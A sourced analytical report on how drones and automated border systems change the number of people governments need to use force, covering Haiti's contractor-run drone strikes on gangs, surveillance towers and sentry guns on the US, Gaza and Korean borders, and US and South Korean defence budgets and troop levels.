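The drones would help someone planning to seize power mainly by saving time in finding and following people. The memo that South Korea's counterintelligence chief wrote before the martial law attempt named 14 people to arrest. If four officers went to each door, detaining everyone at once would take 56 officers. Drones could watch the 14 addresses, so the plotters wouldn't need separate surveillance teams, but the 56 officers would still have to agree to go in and make the arrests.

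## Armed drones against gangs in Haiti

Since 1 March 2025, Haiti's government has used armed drones to kill people in its capital, Port-au-Prince, where gangs hold many neighbourhoods. A person flies each drone, so Haiti offers little evidence about autonomy. It is better evidence of how few people a government needs to use lethal force at home, and of what changes when it hires those people from abroad.

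Haiti is very short of police. It has about 10,000 active officers, down from 13,196 at the end of 2023, for more than 12 million people, according to a Haitian Times article reposted in Carroll's *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (2026). Entering gang territory was also dangerous. The Miami Herald's *Drones, heavy guns and fragile gains* reports that the police lost 25 armoured vehicles to ambushes with trenches, barricades and Molotov cocktails in the months before the drone campaign intensified.

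### The prime minister's task force

Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created the Task Force, the unit behind the strikes. It consists of police officers, army officers and foreign contractors, according to the UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026). The contractors work for Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the military contractor Blackwater. The Miami Herald put the price of the drone operations at $50 million and reported that Washington had approved the hiring.

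The weapons are FPV drones like those used in Ukraine, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). It is less clear who flies them. Il Post says the foreign contractors carry out the attacks alongside some Haitian police, while the UN usually reports that the company "supports" the security forces. Haitian police certainly handle explosive drones, because two officers died in August 2025 when one accidentally exploded at a SWAT base, according to a photo caption in Reuters' *1200 people dead as Haitian security forces ramp up targeting of gangs* (2026). In Amnesty International's *Haiti*, the organisation's Americas director asked the authorities who was operating the drones and under what legal framework.

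It is also hard to establish what rules govern the strikes. A year after they began, the government had told the international community nothing about the Task Force's mandate or composition, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. The US State Department gave Vectus a licence to export defence services to Haiti, but the licence only settles the company's position under American law. In February 2026, 11 months after the strikes began, Fils-Aimé's cabinet adopted a decree that made restoring public security one of its objectives, but that objective does not define whom the state may kill.

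The UN panel points out that international human rights law allows lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Marta Hurtado, a spokesperson for the UN human rights office, said that some or even most of the strikes could be described as targeted killings, because they seemed to be aimed at people identified in advance (UNOG Newsroom's *UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach of gangs*). In September 2025, for example, drones attacked a party that gang members were attending. That attack does not appear to have protected anyone from an immediate threat to their life.

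### Counting the dead

No single count covers the whole campaign, so the table combines figures from several sources. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) quotes the figures from Human Rights Watch and the UN human rights office. Another UN total comes from the Miami Herald. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from the *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) by BINUH, the UN's office in Haiti, and those for the second quarter come from BINUH's *Haiti* (2026).

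| Who counted | Period | Killed by drones | Dead outside the gangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | 1 March 2025 to 21 January 2026 | 1,243 | 43 adults, plus 17 children |
| United Nations | March to December 2025 | 973 | 39 |
| UN human rights office | 1 March 2025 to 15 January 2026 | No total | 60, including deaths from helicopter fire |
| BINUH | January to March 2026 | 523 | 41 |
| BINUH | April to June 2026 | No total | At most 9 |

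The figure of 523 comes from subtracting the 626 people who died in ground operations from the 1,149 who died in all operations against gangs. BINUH did not publish it. The figure of nine for the second quarter includes the injured. Adding the UN's 973 to the 523 gives about 1,500 deaths by the end of March 2026, and the strikes have continued since.

Human Rights Watch (2026) based its count on attacks reported by organisations operating in Haiti. BINUH's human rights staff document deaths themselves, partly through local sources, and classify the dead as gang members or other residents. The two counts may share some records, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent counts would be.

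The number of civilian deaths is the least certain part. Accounts differ on whether the attack on the party in the Simon Pelé area killed three, four or eight children. Since observers disagree about even this well-known strike, the total of 17 children killed over almost 11 months could easily be too low. The civilian count also depends on someone's judgment of which dead men belonged to a gang, in neighbourhoods where gang leaders often stop residents from leaving. An anonymous member of the Task Force told the Miami Herald that harm to bystanders had been extremely small, and advised civilians who didn't want to die to stay out of gang positions, though many have no way to do so.

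Human Rights Watch counted 141 operations, which works out at nearly nine deaths per operation. An operation can involve several drones, as the attack on the party did, so the number of deaths per drone must be lower. Il Post treats each operation as one drone, and so overstates the gap with Ukraine, where an FPV drone usually kills one person. Crowding also explains part of the difference. The deadliest strike killed 57 people, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*.

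### Drones and police on the ground

Ground operations have killed more people than drones, but drones' share of the deaths has grown. The UN human rights office counted 3,497 deaths in security operations between March 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to CounterVortex's *New international 'Gang Suppression Force' for Haiti*. Human Rights Watch's count of drone deaths, which covers six more days, equals 36 percent of that total. In the first quarter of 2026, the share was 46 percent, based only on BINUH's figures.

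The split between drones and ground forces is partly artificial. In Bel-Air, in the centre of the capital, police went door to door while explosive drones struck in direct support. The drones may have made possible some raids that police would not otherwise have attempted, and BINUH would have recorded anyone officers shot dead in those raids as killed by ground forces.

In the same quarter, residents who did not belong to gangs made up 25 percent of the dead in ground operations and 8 percent in drone operations. Taken at face value, these figures mean that drone operations were much better than police on the ground at distinguishing gang members from other residents. A pilot who can watch a target for some time may well choose better than an officer under fire. But observers might be quicker to label a man a gang member when a drone has killed him beside a known gang leader's house, so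 the real gap could be smaller.

The campaign was much safer for police than for anyone else. One officer died and nine were injured in security operations that quarter. Officials told the Miami Herald that vehicle losses had fallen from 25 to none since the new tactics began, but those tactics included heavy machine guns on armoured vehicles as well as drones.

### Two hundred contractors

The Task Force had 129 personnel in January 2026, according to the Miami Herald, and the Haitian Times counted about 200 contractors in November. That is about 2 percent of the number of police officers, but the programme caused nearly half of the deaths in security operations early in the year. Nobody has published how many Haitian officers work with the Task Force.

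Most of the 200 are probably not pilots, since the Task Force also carries out surveillance and has helped with raids on the ground. The 141 operations up to January average about three a week. The crew of four near Kupiansk, in Ukraine, launched at least seven drones in one day, so two or three crews of that size could have flown all the Haitian strikes. Finding and watching the targets would take more people, but a few dozen in total may be enough.

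Haitian institutions had little power to stop them:

- Parliament has ceased to function, according to Human Rights Watch's *US: Deportations to Haiti Endanger Lives*. In January 2026 a United Nations (2026) report could point only to an electoral calendar for choosing a new one.
- The courts barely work. Prosecutors stopped work over pay from mid-November 2025 to the end of February 2026, while the strikes were at their most frequent. As of its report on that winter, BINUH knew of no investigation into deaths caused by the security forces or the company.
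- The National Police does not oversee the Task Force, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. The police chief, Vladimir Paraison, is unlikely to object, because he ran the Task Force himself until August 2025.

A decree of December 2025 makes it even harder to hold anyone responsible. Only a special court may now try current or former senior officials for crimes in office, and any decision needs two thirds of the Senate, but Haiti has no Senate. Haitians who spoke to the UN panel thought the aim was to protect officials accused of corruption, but the decree would also protect a prime minister who ordered unlawful strikes.

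The Transitional Presidential Council, which then shared executive power with Prime Minister Fils-Aimé, came closest to removing him. A majority of its members voted to dismiss him in January 2026, in a struggle over who would govern next. The head of the American embassy said publicly that keeping him was "essential", and when the council's mandate expired on 7 February, full executive power passed to his cabinet.

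Most of the people who could still have ended the strikes were foreigners. The US government could have withdrawn the export licence, Vectus could have left if the Haitian government stopped paying, and the contractors could have refused to fly. But the contractors have less to fear from Haitian opinion than a local officer does, because they don't live among the victims' relatives. According to Il Post's source, they stay out of sight and spend most of their time in a closed hotel in the city centre.

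Leaders hired outsiders to avoid depending on their own forces long before drones existed, and Fils-Aimé had an unusually good reason to do so. The UN panel found that gang leaders often get advance warning of operations from contacts in the police and the government. An officer who sells such a warning defeats an order just as one who refuses it does, but he protects a gang leader rather than the public. Officers' consciences did not reliably restrain the police either. The UN documented 247 actual or attempted summary executions by security forces between March 2025 and mid-January 2026, which killed 196 people, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti violence kills over 5,500 in ten months, UN says*. Replacing Haitian police with foreign pilots therefore removed a weaker safeguard than it would in a country with a disciplined force.

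### Streets without police

The strikes weakened the gangs. They stopped expanding in much of the capital, and their leaders began avoiding public appearances. Traffic returned to a main road through the city centre in January 2026, and a police station reopened at a junction that gangs had held for almost two years. By November the gangs had abandoned several central neighbourhoods, which gave the drones fewer targets there. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police take a strategic checkpoint on a mountain near Kenscoff, south of the capital.

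The drones could not hold territory. In January the Task Force and specialised police units broke into the home of Jimmy Chérizier, the best-known gang leader, who had already gone. They held his house and the one next door for two hours, then blew them up. In March the UN panel reported that security forces had not fully retaken any gang territory and that every top gang leader was still free. The panel was also told that the aim had been to weaken the gangs' networks, not to catch their leaders. The leaders had adapted by moving constantly, digging underground shelters and surrounding themselves with civilians.

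Many gang members moved to other areas. Some regrouped in Carrefour, a crowded district where they felt safer from drones, and others went to the hills around Kenscoff, where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August. In the Plaine du Cul-de-Sac and Cité Soleil, on the edge of the capital, fighting between gangs killed 463 people between April and June. BINUH's *Intensification of Gang Violence in the Plaine du Cul-de-Sac Area* (2026) describes the operations there, some of which the company supported, as limited, and attributes part of the harm to the lack of a sustained police presence.

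Killing gang members did not clearly reduce their number either. Some members earn as little as $1.15 a day, and Paraison said that if 20 died today, 100 would be ready tomorrow. The gangs replaced some of their losses with children.

Even the Task Force member who praised the drones to the Miami Herald wanted police and foreign troops to occupy the cleared areas. The UN-backed Gang Suppression Force is supposed to have 5,500 personnel, but it was still far short of that at the end of October, according to The Rio Times' *Haiti Anti-Gang Force Gets 600-Ton Airlift* (2026). The force uses drones only for reconnaissance. Soldiers from El Salvador arrived in October with their own explosive drones, and three of the soldiers died in an accident with one. The clergyman who credited drones with the checkpoint near Kenscoff doubted that there were enough soldiers and police to guard the neighbourhoods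 they had recently taken.

Haiti's government is therefore hiring police while also paying for drones. In October 2025 it set out to add at least 4,000 officers, and a year later more than 3,200 had graduated. To train them that quickly, it has cut the police course from seven months to less than four.

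## Border towers, cameras and sentry guns

Keeping one guard at a border post at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four people on 40-hour weeks, and on most days they see nothing. Boredom doesn't affect cameras or radar, so governments have found watching the easiest part of a guard's job to automate. Stopping the people these machines detect is harder. How far the United States, Israel and South Korea have automated their borders depends largely on whether they want to arrest people who cross or are prepared to shoot them.

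### How a tower finds a person

A typical autonomous tower on an American border carries a radar and cameras for day and night. When the radar detects something moving, a camera turns towards it and software classifies it as a person, a vehicle or an animal. If it is a person or a vehicle, the system tracks it and alerts the Border Patrol, which guards the land between official crossings. An agent looks at the picture and decides whether to send anyone.

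Older towers send video to a control room, where somebody has to watch it. Defense One (2026) describes a new tower from the contractor GDIT with enough computing power to recognise objects itself, so it does not have to send full-quality video to people and can use a satellite link. It runs on solar power instead of diesel, which should save trips to refuel it.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 funds new towers on the land borders only if they are autonomous, which it defines roughly as able to detect, identify and track people in real time without continuous human control. The towers carry no weapons, so only their surveillance is autonomous.

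A hypothetical example shows how much labour this might save. Suppose the government has 2,300 towers, the number it plans for 2034, and one person can watch the video from ten of them. Constant watching would take 690 eight-hour shifts a day. If each tower instead sends ten alerts a day and each alert takes three minutes to check, watching would take 144 shifts. But if one alert in 20 requires two agents to drive out for two hours, that adds 575 shifts under either arrangement. The software would then cut watching by nearly 80 percent but total work by only 43 percent. If the new towers also spot people whom the old ones missed, agents in the field will have more to do.

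### More towers and more agents

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, gives two figures for the number of existing towers on all American borders, 803 and 830, on consecutive pages of its June 2026 report. Some of these towers still need people to watch their video. The government planned to add AI to 148 of them this year, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026).

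Of the 2,300 towers planned for March 2034, 1,497 would be new long-range towers for coasts and waters, so most of the expansion would do little to relieve agents on the Mexican border. GAO reports that officials expect about $1 billion from the 2025 law for new towers and upgrades, which may not be enough. In 2024 the government approved $34 million for up to 42 towers, or about $810,000 each. At that price, 1,497 towers would cost $1.2 billion.

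The same law provides $46.5 billion for walls and other barriers, about $6.2 billion for border technology of all kinds, and $4.1 billion to hire and train border staff, with the aim of adding 3,000 Border Patrol agents. Funding more technology and more agents together suggests that Congress did not expect towers to replace agents.

Staffing since 2000 doesn't suggest that towers have replaced agents either. The Border Patrol grew from about 9,200 agents in 2000 to a peak of 21,444 in 2011, while the government was building its first networks of towers and sensors. By 2017 it had fallen to about 19,400. (DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) gives "more than 21,000", which probably counts posts rather than agents.) The fall since 2011 is not good evidence of automation, because the agency was trying to hire. It has missed its staffing targets in recent years, according to GAO's *Resources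 Deployed and Challenges Faced in Securing the Northern Border* (2026).

### What the auditors found

American auditors have reviewed border surveillance for two decades and have often found the results disappointing. The first large programme, a network of towers, sensors and databases called ISIS, began in 1997. According to EFF, the Homeland Security inspector general concluded a few years later that it had led to few apprehensions and that checking its video and alerts used up staff time. Its successor, SBInet, cost about $1 billion and covered 53 miles of Arizona before the government cancelled it in 2011.

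The next programmes were slow to arrive. In 2021 the inspector general found that the border agency had installed only about 28 percent of the surveillance technology planned under a 2017 presidential order, and that most sectors on the Mexican border still relied mainly on obsolete systems, according to MeriTalk. Senior agents said that remote cameras had doubled their "operational capability", mostly by letting them see areas they had hardly covered before, according to Homeland Security Today. The doubling is the agents' impression rather than a measurement, and it refers to better coverage, not fewer agents.

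In 2017, more than a decade after towers started going up, GAO found that the Border Patrol could not yet fully quantify their effect on its work, according to Reason. There still seems to be no published estimate of how many agents a tower saves.

Breakdowns have reduced any saving in staff. In October 2024 NBC News reported that about 150 of the 500 cameras in one of the main tower systems were out of service. Officials told GAO that availability had improved since February 2025 because of spare parts and new equipment. FedScoop reported that some automated sensors were not built for the cold on the Canadian border, where the ground stays frozen for much of the year.

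The Canadian border also offers the clearest evidence about staffing. Between the 2019 and 2024 fiscal years, the Border Patrol installed more surveillance technology there while the number of agents fell by about 6 percent. This does not show that technology replaced agents, because the equipment needs specialists to monitor it, and only 77 percent of their posts were filled in 2024, down from 84 percent in 2018. GAO concluded that the Border Patrol could not fully monitor what it had installed (Government Executive (2026)). Apprehensions had more than tripled in the meantime, and the agency was short of both specialists to monitor the equipment and agents to respond.

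Officials say the technology frees agents for other tasks, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration’s $46 billion 'smart wall' races ahead on the US-Mexico border* (2026). They may be right, particularly about towers with newer software. But crossings from Mexico are at their lowest in decades, which would give agents more free time even without the towers. Stricter asylum and deportation policies probably account for much of the drop.

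### The fence around Gaza

Israel completed a much more elaborate barrier around Gaza in 2021. It had concrete walls, sensors, observation towers and what New Lines Magazine calls "automated machine-gun nests", while drones, satellites and balloons monitored the territory behind it.

The guns were only partly automated. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) describes the Sentry Tech, a gun turret that the Israeli army used on this border. When its cameras detected someone, the system alerted an operator, who took control and decided whether to fire. The operator could first warn the person through a loudspeaker. The soldiers who watched the screens, known as lookouts, were mostly young women doing their military service. Many worked at Nahal Oz, a base less than a kilometre from the fence.

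According to Ynet, the military's own inquiry found that the barrier had created a false sense of security and that commanders' confidence in it led them to keep fewer troops along the border. This is the only one of the three borders where a government clearly replaced guards with equipment, although the inquiry also blamed the army's belief that Hamas was a secondary threat. That belief would have given commanders a reason to move troops elsewhere even without the barrier.

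The attack began at 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023. According to the military's findings, as reported by JNS, some 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches in the fence under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. Israeli planners had expected an invasion at up to eight points, DW reports.

The attackers targeted the equipment as well as the soldiers. Gunmen shot at cameras, and videos released by Hamas show small drones dropping explosives on towers that held guns and communications equipment. It is unclear how much damage the drones did. A source told Israel Hayom (2025) that the "suicide drones" Hamas sent against the defences along the fence did no significant damage, but that may refer only to drones that crash into their targets, not those that drop grenades.

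Attacking the system's operators was at least as effective. The first 65 attackers reached Nahal Oz at 6:30, a minute after the attack began, according to a timeline in Israel National News. Lookouts cannot watch screens or aim guns while hiding from gunmen. At 10:20 the attackers took seven lookouts to Gaza, and at noon they set fire to the base, killing 15 soldiers. A remotely piloted Israeli drone killed several attackers near the women's quarters at 8:04, which saved 11 soldiers, but the rest of the defence depended on people who were already at the base or could drive there.

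Remote control moved the lookouts away from the fence, where an intruder could reach them, but it also gathered them in one place. A commander who needs only a few operators has to keep fewer people loyal, but an enemy also has to capture fewer.

The sensors did not fail completely. Before the attack, the lookouts reported unusual movements near the fence, and their reports reached the division's command and its intelligence officer, but a separate military inquiry found that their superiors misread the reports (Israel National News). A week before the attack, a test explosion on a beam supporting part of the fence brought no military response, according to a report on the barrier described by The Jerusalem Post. Better cameras would not have helped much with either mistake, but more soldiers near the fence might have helped, even if their commanders had still misread the warnings.

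The opposite remedy, letting the guns fire by themselves, could keep them working if the control room were lost, but they would still fail if someone shot out their cameras. A gun that fires at whatever moves near Gaza would also sooner or later kill a farmer or a child. The report on the barrier also calls the machine guns outdated and says that proposals to replace them with heavier weapons were not carried out.

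### What the SGR-A1 could do

The sentry gun that appears most often in articles about killer robots is the SGR-A1, which the South Korean company Samsung Techwin finished developing in 2006 for the border with North Korea. It detected people by their heat and movement, alerted a control centre, and could reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

According to SIPRI, the gun's autonomy ended there. A person then took over, questioned the intruder through the gun's microphone and loudspeaker, and decided whether to shoot. Each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Running it day and night would take eight or nine, about as many as a post with two sentries. The gun kept those people out of the line of fire, but it would have reduced the number needed only if one team had run several guns.

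Sources disagree about where South Korea used the gun. SIPRI states that it was never fielded in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip about four kilometres wide between the two Koreas, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. But Engadget reported in 2010 that the army had put a pair of the robots in the zone for a trial, and an article that SIPRI cites is headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". The armistice ban doesn't rule out a deployment, since both Koreas keep armed guard posts in the zone despite it. Most likely, the army ran a small trial in or beside the DMZ that never led to regular use. South Korea also tried the gun in Iraq and Afghanistan, and had retired it by 2017.

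DODAAM originally designed a later Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, to work by itself, detecting a person up to three kilometres away, questioning him and shooting him. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password and then give the command to fire. The company told the BBC in 2015 that every customer used that mode. The gun still had a setting for firing without supervision, so a person stayed in charge only because customers preferred it.

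Customers in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar bought the gun to protect air bases and other important sites. A ruler could also put it around a palace, but it would be most useful on an empty perimeter at night, because it recognises human shapes but cannot tell rebels from palace staff.

### A post with nobody in it

South Korea has since put most of its effort into cameras along the fence south of the DMZ. In January 2025 the army's 22nd Division began using AI image analysis in its surveillance system there, according to DefenseMirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025). The defence ministry now intends to cut the number of soldiers on guard from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, Stars and Stripes (2026) reports. The main reason is a shortage of young men to conscript.

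If the army carries this out, it will be the largest replacement of guards by machines on any of these borders. It would still leave 6,000 soldiers on a line about 250 kilometres long, or 24 per kilometre. If they all stood watch in three shifts, one would be on duty every 125 metres.

The ministry may miss the schedule because it has only about 1 percent of the graphics processors it needs for its AI projects, and no centre to house more, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Defense Plan to Cut Guard Personnel by 16,000 in Doubt*. But processors are easier to buy than most things an army needs, and the ministry has 14 years to get them and find a building for them.

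Brigades from the army's front-line divisions now take turns guarding the fence. According to *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026), the 5th and 22nd Divisions will get dedicated guard units on 1 October 2027, which will let the combat troops behind them spend their time training. Some of the soldiers who leave the fence will therefore stay in the army and do other work.

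The military plans to go further at one guard post inside the DMZ. South Korea demolished 11 of these posts under a 2018 agreement with the North and is now rebuilding them. Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* describes a model post, due in 2029, where soldiers will not live in peacetime and will go only for operations. A tower will carry cameras, laser sensors and foliage-penetrating radar to monitor the area, and operators will be able to respond to an intrusion with remotely controlled machine guns and grenade launchers.

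This is close to what the designers of the SGR-A1 intended. It arms the system and removes soldiers from the post, but a soldier will still fire the guns remotely. The normal response to North Korean troops who cross the line is a broadcast followed by warning shots. Some of the people who cross are defectors, and someone has to go out and lead them through the minefields.

The South Korean army doesn't yet have robots for dangerous missions in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ). The army chief proposed using robots and drones for them after a North Korean mine injured three soldiers on 21 September 2026. The authorities are still studying how to do this safely, partly because a machine might accidentally cross the military demarcation line (Bahk 2026, *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*).

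### Arrest, shoot or stop a tank

On all three borders, software has taken over much more of the surveillance than of the response to what is detected. Shooting can be automated with simple technology, so technical difficulty doesn't explain the difference. From the early 1970s, East Germany lined parts of its western border with devices that needed no computer or operator and sprayed metal fragments at anyone who disturbed a wire. It still kept more than 40,000 border troops, who patrolled, repaired the fence and arrested people long before they reached the fence.

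Border guards are still needed wherever the government wants people arrested. In the United States, a crossing usually ends in an arrest, and courts and voters would not accept machine guns on the towers. If a government is willing to kill people who cross, it doesn't need guards to arrest them, and the number it keeps depends on how far it trusts a machine to choose whom to shoot. South Korea's border with North Korea is somewhere in between, since hardly any civilians live near it but the wrong shot could start a war.

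NATO plans to use automated systems on its border with Russia and Belarus for military defence rather than arrests. In January 2026 General Thomas Lowin, a senior officer at the alliance's land command, described an "automated zone" that would not rely on human ground forces. Its sensors would detect an enemy and activate drones, semi-autonomous combat vehicles, ground robots and automatic air defences, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. NATO hopes to have the zone in place by the end of 2027 (Ukrainska Pravda's *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* (2026)).

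This project would automate interception more than any other current border project, but most of it is still a plan. Work has begun, but each member state decides on its own part, UNN reports. The plan doesn't remove any soldiers. The zone would sit in front of the area where conventional troops would fight, to delay and weaken an invasion before it reaches them. Someone would also have to restock the weapons, and Lowin expects ammunition depots near the border for that.

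Lowin added that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility". That could mean that an officer approves every shot, as with the guns at Gaza, or that an officer switches the zone on when an invasion begins and is responsible for whatever it then destroys. The second arrangement would need far fewer people, and the pressure to adopt it would be strongest in the first hours of an attack, when operators have too many targets to approve one by one.

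## Budgets and troop numbers in the United States and South Korea

NATO's automated zone and South Korea's unstaffed guard post are still mostly plans, and defence budgets do not yet show clearly whether such plans will reduce the number of soldiers. Budgets could give an early sign, because governments publish them and an army has to buy a machine before it can replace anyone with it. But in the United States, planned spending on drones and the authorised number of troops have risen together. South Korea has lost about a third of its troops since the early 2000s, mostly for reasons that have little to do with machines.

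### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) says the idea came from Ukraine but the likely opponent was China. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, wanted to overcome the Chinese military's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more forces". Replicator was meant to make up for forces the United States didn't have, and nobody presented it as a way to manage with fewer. Officials also stressed that the systems would supplement expensive weapons, not replace them.

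The sums were small by Pentagon standards. The department asked to move $300 million from other programmes in fiscal year 2023, secured $200 million from Congress for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025, which comes to $1 billion at most. (An American fiscal year starts in the previous October, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.)

The first units had completed training and begun operating Replicator systems by August 2024, according to Defense Daily's *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now*. That was about a year after the programme was announced, which is quick for the Pentagon, but the programme fell well short of its target for the number of systems. A former defence official cited by the Congressional Research Service said the department had fielded only hundreds by the summer of 2025. Outsiders can't check that figure because the Pentagon kept most details of the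 programme secret.

Defense One reports that in late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and moved it into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Replicator's second part, defense against small drones, had already moved to a separate task force.

### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. The Trump administration asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, which DefenseScoop (2026) calculated to be an increase of more than 24,000 percent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) suggests that this would be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

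Total drone spending would grow much less than that. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance, so part of the increase is money that other offices would otherwise have requested. Pentagon-wide totals give a fairer comparison. The fiscal 2026 total was $16.5 billion, which DefenseScoop breaks down as $13.4 billion for autonomy and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. The 2027 request for drones and drone defences was $75 billion, about four and a half times as much. That ratio may still be too high if the 2026 figure left out some of the training and maintenance.

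Officials use the name "Drone Dominance" for two things. In the *FY2027 Budget Request* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's second name for the Defense Department), it is the heading for $53.6 billion of DAWG's money. But at a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March, the name referred only to an effort on small first-person-view drones, with DAWG taking the lead on larger attack drones. That narrower programme began in December 2025 with a plan to spend about $1 billion on more than 300,000 small drones over two years. The $53.6 billion under the budget heading is about 50 times that amount.

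### What counts as autonomy

The Pentagon's budget category for autonomy includes much remote operation. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, reports that the $13.4 billion requested for 2026 was for "autonomous and remotely operated systems" and was spread across 348 budget lines. A drone that a pilot steers from take-off to impact would qualify. The total therefore measures spending on uncrewed systems, and the share spent on systems that could do any stated task without an operator is unknown.

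The 2027 request is even broader. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down the $53.6 billion as follows:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defending against uncrewed systems | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack ("contested logistics") | 13.5 | 25% |
| "Collaborative autonomy" | 4.5 | 8% |
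| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Less than a third of the money would buy uncrewed systems, and more than a quarter would pay for defenses against other people's. Collaborative autonomy, presumably software that lets machines coordinate with each other, is the only item named for autonomy. Its 8 percent share probably understates the autonomous part of the budget, because some other items probably include autonomous machines, such as interceptors that steer themselves. Part of the money in the last item would pay for people.

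The Pentagon's 2026 request favored aircraft and surface vessels over ground vehicles. Breaking Defense (2025) lists $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft and $1.7 billion for autonomous surface vessels, but only $210 million for autonomous ground vehicles. That is less than 2 percent of the money for autonomy, although ground robots are the machines that have most directly taken over work from foot soldiers in Ukraine. The same budget confirmed that the Army was cancelling its Robotic Combat Vehicle.

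The Army had failed with robots before that vehicle. Bidochko lists the vehicle with Future Combat Systems, an earlier and much larger programme, as efforts that stalled on cost or survivability. The Army has since set up an organisation called Mission Autonomy to try again, whose priorities include supply and casualty evacuation. At its launch in Detroit, someone with years of experience in Army robotics asked whether this was just another reset.

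### What Congress has approved

Almost all of DAWG's request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a party with a narrow Senate majority pass a budget bill without the other party's votes. The Pentagon's ordinary money is "discretionary", meaning Congress votes on it every year in an appropriations bill. The administration asked for another $350 billion as "mandatory" money through reconciliation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), $53.6 billion of DAWG's request was mandatory and only $1 billion was discretionary.

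In October, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation to increase the stockpile of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but it is more likely the same money, since the Congressional Research Service also lists the $53.6 billion as a reconciliation request.

Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). A smaller bill might still be possible, but Rogers wanted it to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

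The ordinary bills contain far less for DAWG. The version that passed the House and those from the committees that had acted by September gave it only the $1 billion of discretionary money. The Senate Appropriations Committee went further in November. Its *Defense, 2027* describes $6.2 billion for drones and drone defences, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, which would bring DAWG's total to $4 billion if that is on top of the original request. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to hold back some of DAWG's funds, and some of Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivers reports it already owes Congress.

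The table shows these sums alongside the number of full-time troops, which Congress also sets each year. The troop figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) and *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), both named after the annual defence authorisation act.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence budget requested | $961.6 billion | $1,450 billion |
| Requested for uncrewed and autonomous systems | $13.4 billion (1.4%) | $54.6 billion for DAWG (3.8%) |
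| Approved for DAWG | $0.23 billion (0.02% of the enacted $1.01 trillion) | $1 billion to $4 billion in draft bills (0.1% to 0.4%) |
| Active-duty troops | 1,302,800 (enacted) | 1,342,900 (requested) |

The two figures in the second row are not strictly comparable, because DAWG's figure includes drone defences. The total enacted for autonomy in 2026 is hard to establish, because Congress dealt with the money in hundreds of separate budget lines.

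### More drones and more troops

The United States raised its authorised number of troops by 26,100 in fiscal 2026, and the administration wants another 40,100 in 2027. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have both accepted the second increase, which would give the country its largest authorised active force since 2022.

The Army wants 15,000 more people, mainly for air defence, artillery, cyber operations and units that counter uncrewed aircraft. Drones are the reason for some of this increase, because defending against an enemy with thousands of cheap drones is work that hardly existed ten years ago, and much of it currently needs people.

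Drones may still be replacing soldiers. The requested budget was 44 percent larger than the one enacted for 2026, which could pay for more of both. Without the drones, the Army might have asked for, say, 20,000 more people instead of 15,000, and two years of data can't rule that out.

Authorised active strength in the United States fell 11 percent, from about 1,432,000 in fiscal 2011 to 1,276,700 in 2025, while American forces were making heavy use of drones, but the changes in each service give little sign that drones were the cause. The Army and the Marines account for slightly more than the whole drop, and the Navy grew a little. Cuts caused by drones would probably have shown up in the Air Force, which flies most of the large ones, but it barely shrank if one includes the Space Force, most of whose people came from it. The Congressional Research Service links the Army's cuts to the end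 of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and notes that difficulty in finding recruits may have contributed later. In its report on the 2024 bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee chose lower numbers than the services had requested because it thought "unreachable" targets would encourage them to lower their standards.

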